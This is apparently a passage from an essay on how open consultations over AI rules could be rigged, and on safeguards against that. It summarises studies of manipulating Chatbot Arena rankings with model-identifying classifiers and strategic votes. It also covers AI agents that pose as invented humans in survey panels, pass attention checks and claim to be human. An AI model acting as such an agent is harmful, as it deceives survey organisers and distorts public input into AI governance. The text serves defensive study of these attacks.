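Getting 50 people into an open consultation may take only a message to a group chat. The closest evidence on rigging an open vote about AI comes from public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes.

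In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack using records of 1.7 million votes. They first trained simple classifiers to recognise a model by its word choice, which worked more than 95% of the time for most models on the best prompts. The simulated attacker then voted for the target model whenever it appeared. Raising one of the top five models by one place took between 322 and 1,236 votes. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes, but the attacker had to enter about 206,000 prompts because the target rarely came up.

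Without defences, the attack would have cost about $440, nearly all of it for training the classifier. Chatbot Arena already had some protection against bots, and its operators knew of no real attempts. The researchers worked with them on further defences, including logins. They also estimated that rejecting repeated prompts would cost an attacker about $2.20 per prompt, or roughly $450,000 for the attack on first place. Random selection is therefore a strong defence when each extra attempt is expensive.

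Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, found that an attacker can also gain from votes on other models. In their tests on about 100,000 votes, adding fewer than 2,000 strategic votes could often raise a model two or three places, and adding up to 10,000 raised some models by as many as 20. Adding ten copies of a well-chosen competitor moved one model from 19th place to fourth, because the model beat that competitor more reliably than its rivals did. Polis has a similar weakness, because near-duplicate statements can change its opinion groups.

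These leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each AI model's strength from its wins and losses and has no bridging rule. A one-sided bloc would therefore find it harder to promote a principle through Polis than a model on a leaderboard. But the top five models each had between about 14,500 and 77,500 votes, while a statement in the 2023 consultation had around 140, so a few dozen people could have much more influence on a statement's result.

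### Invited samples and AI respondents

An invited random sample is much harder to pack. If a campaign's members make up 1% of the population, a sample of 1,000 will include about ten of them, and the chance of getting 50 is negligible. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, describes a consultation on online content that invited people at random. The government texted 200,000 random phone numbers, so a campaign could not choose who received the texts. Thousands of people volunteered, and the organisers chose 447 who matched the population's demographics.

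But even if people are invited at random, the volunteers won't necessarily be a random sample. Suppose 1% of the people invited belong to a campaign and all of them accept, while only 10% of the others do. The campaign then makes up about 9% of the volunteers. Matching the final group to the population by age or region wouldn't remove this bias if the campaign has members of every age and in every region.

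Many consultations instead recruit from commercial survey panels, whose members are paid to answer surveys. The 2023 experiment recruited its participants this way, through the company PureSpectrum. An attacker might try to get AI agents into such a panel.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that answers surveys as an invented person, remembers its earlier answers and types with plausible mistakes. It failed only 10 of 6,000 attention checks. When Westwood told it to favour Republicans, it chose the Republican candidate 97.3% of the time, up from 38.3%, but still reported the party of the person it was imitating. An attacker faking agreement between camps would also need agents that appear to belong to one camp while giving the answers the attacker wants.

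Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 such agents could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election. The polls averaged 1,599 respondents, so 52 agents would be about 3% of an average sample. But these polls were nearly tied, and promoting a principle from far below a bridging cut-off would take many more agents.

Researchers disagree about how many AI agents are already in survey panels. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave 12 detection tests to AI agents, to 211 people in person and to respondents on seven platforms. The share who failed at least one of the five most effective tests was 2.4% among the people tested in person, 6% on Prolific and 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Some of those who failed may have been people pasting in text.

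A study funded by Prolific found far fewer. It flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. The study used only participants with high approval ratings, which could explain part of the difference, and it relied on Prolific's own detector, which outside researchers can't test. Both studies suggest that the choice of panel matters a great deal.

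In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than staying in a well-run panel, which checks devices and tracks each member's behaviour over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but their objection is good. An attacker would need 50 accounts that pass these checks and get into the sample.

Cost is a weaker barrier. Zhang and colleagues let one developer with full knowledge of their tests build an agent. The final version was never caught, though it didn't attempt one of the five tests. It cost $6.23 per survey and participants earned $1, so it would be useless for making money from surveys. But someone trying to change an AI's rules wouldn't care about the payment, and 50 completed surveys would cost only about $310, plus the cost of the accounts. Less specialised agents are cheaper still. In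 *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents 40 times each, and three ran on a local computer with no usage fees.

Agents may be harder to detect in Polis than in an ordinary survey. Zhang and colleagues' most effective test was based on how respondents typed, and Rilla and colleagues found that written answers distinguished agents from people better than timing or ratings did. A Polis participant, however, can vote on every statement without typing anything. Organisers could ask for a short explanation of one or two votes, but they would need to record how people typed as well as what they wrote. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that text detectors did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole person, though the agents still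 left traces in their behaviour.

Asking participants whether they are AIs would catch some agents. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), browser agents often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys meant for people. But seven of the nine models that Westwood tested claimed to be human when told to act human, so the question mostly catches agents whose operators haven't tried to hide them.

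### Safeguards for a constitution process

The best protection is to invite people at random from a list that an attacker can't join, such as home addresses. Westwood thinks address-based samples are probably immune to AI respondents. Paying people well and sending reminders also helps, because when more invitees accept, organised groups make up a smaller share of the volunteers. In the earlier example, if half of the other invitees accepted instead of a tenth, the campaign's share would fall from 9% to 2%.

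Identity checks matter most when organisers have to use an open process or a commercial panel, but they can't stop 50 real people from following the same instructions. A separate organisation could check identities and issue anonymous voting links, so the developer never learns how anyone voted.

Organisers should also give every participant the same number of statements, chosen at random. In the illustration, this would limit the 50 to about ten votes on X, too few to get it adopted, though they could still block Y.

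Fixing the opinion groups before voting would prevent the most extreme kind of blocking. Organisers could form the groups from an earlier survey on other questions, so that a bloc couldn't gain a veto by voting oddly on the principles. If the 50 had answered that survey like the smaller group, Y would score 0.70 instead of 0.07. But whoever writes the survey would decide which divisions count, and a real minority that the survey overlooks would lose its veto too. Attackers could also lie in the survey, though they would have to choose a group before seeing the principles.

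Publishing the votes lets outsiders check whether a result depends on a small group that voted alike. They could recalculate Y's score without the 50 and see it rise to 0.79, though this wouldn't prove that the 50 had conspired. Publishing after voting closes is safer. Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that attackers could avoid detection on a leaderboard by copying its public ranking when voting on models they didn't care about. Organisers should also publish the statements they removed and every change of wording, since outsiders can't detect manipulation by the organisers from the votes alone.

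A new random sample of people could hold a second vote on the final text. The first vote would then only produce a shortlist, with a lower cut-off of perhaps 0.60. If the groups were fixed, both X and Y would reach the shortlist even after the 50 had voted. A new sample without the bloc would then reject X at 0.62 and adopt Y at 0.79. Participants would also vote on the developer's wording rather than their own, so they could reject a principle whose meaning had changed in editing. OpenAI's 2025 exercise did not include a second vote of this kind.

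A second vote costs more and takes longer, and it protects against the developer only if the developer has agreed in advance to adopt the result or publicly explain why not. No published experiment seems to have tested these safeguards together against people trying to manipulate a real consultation.
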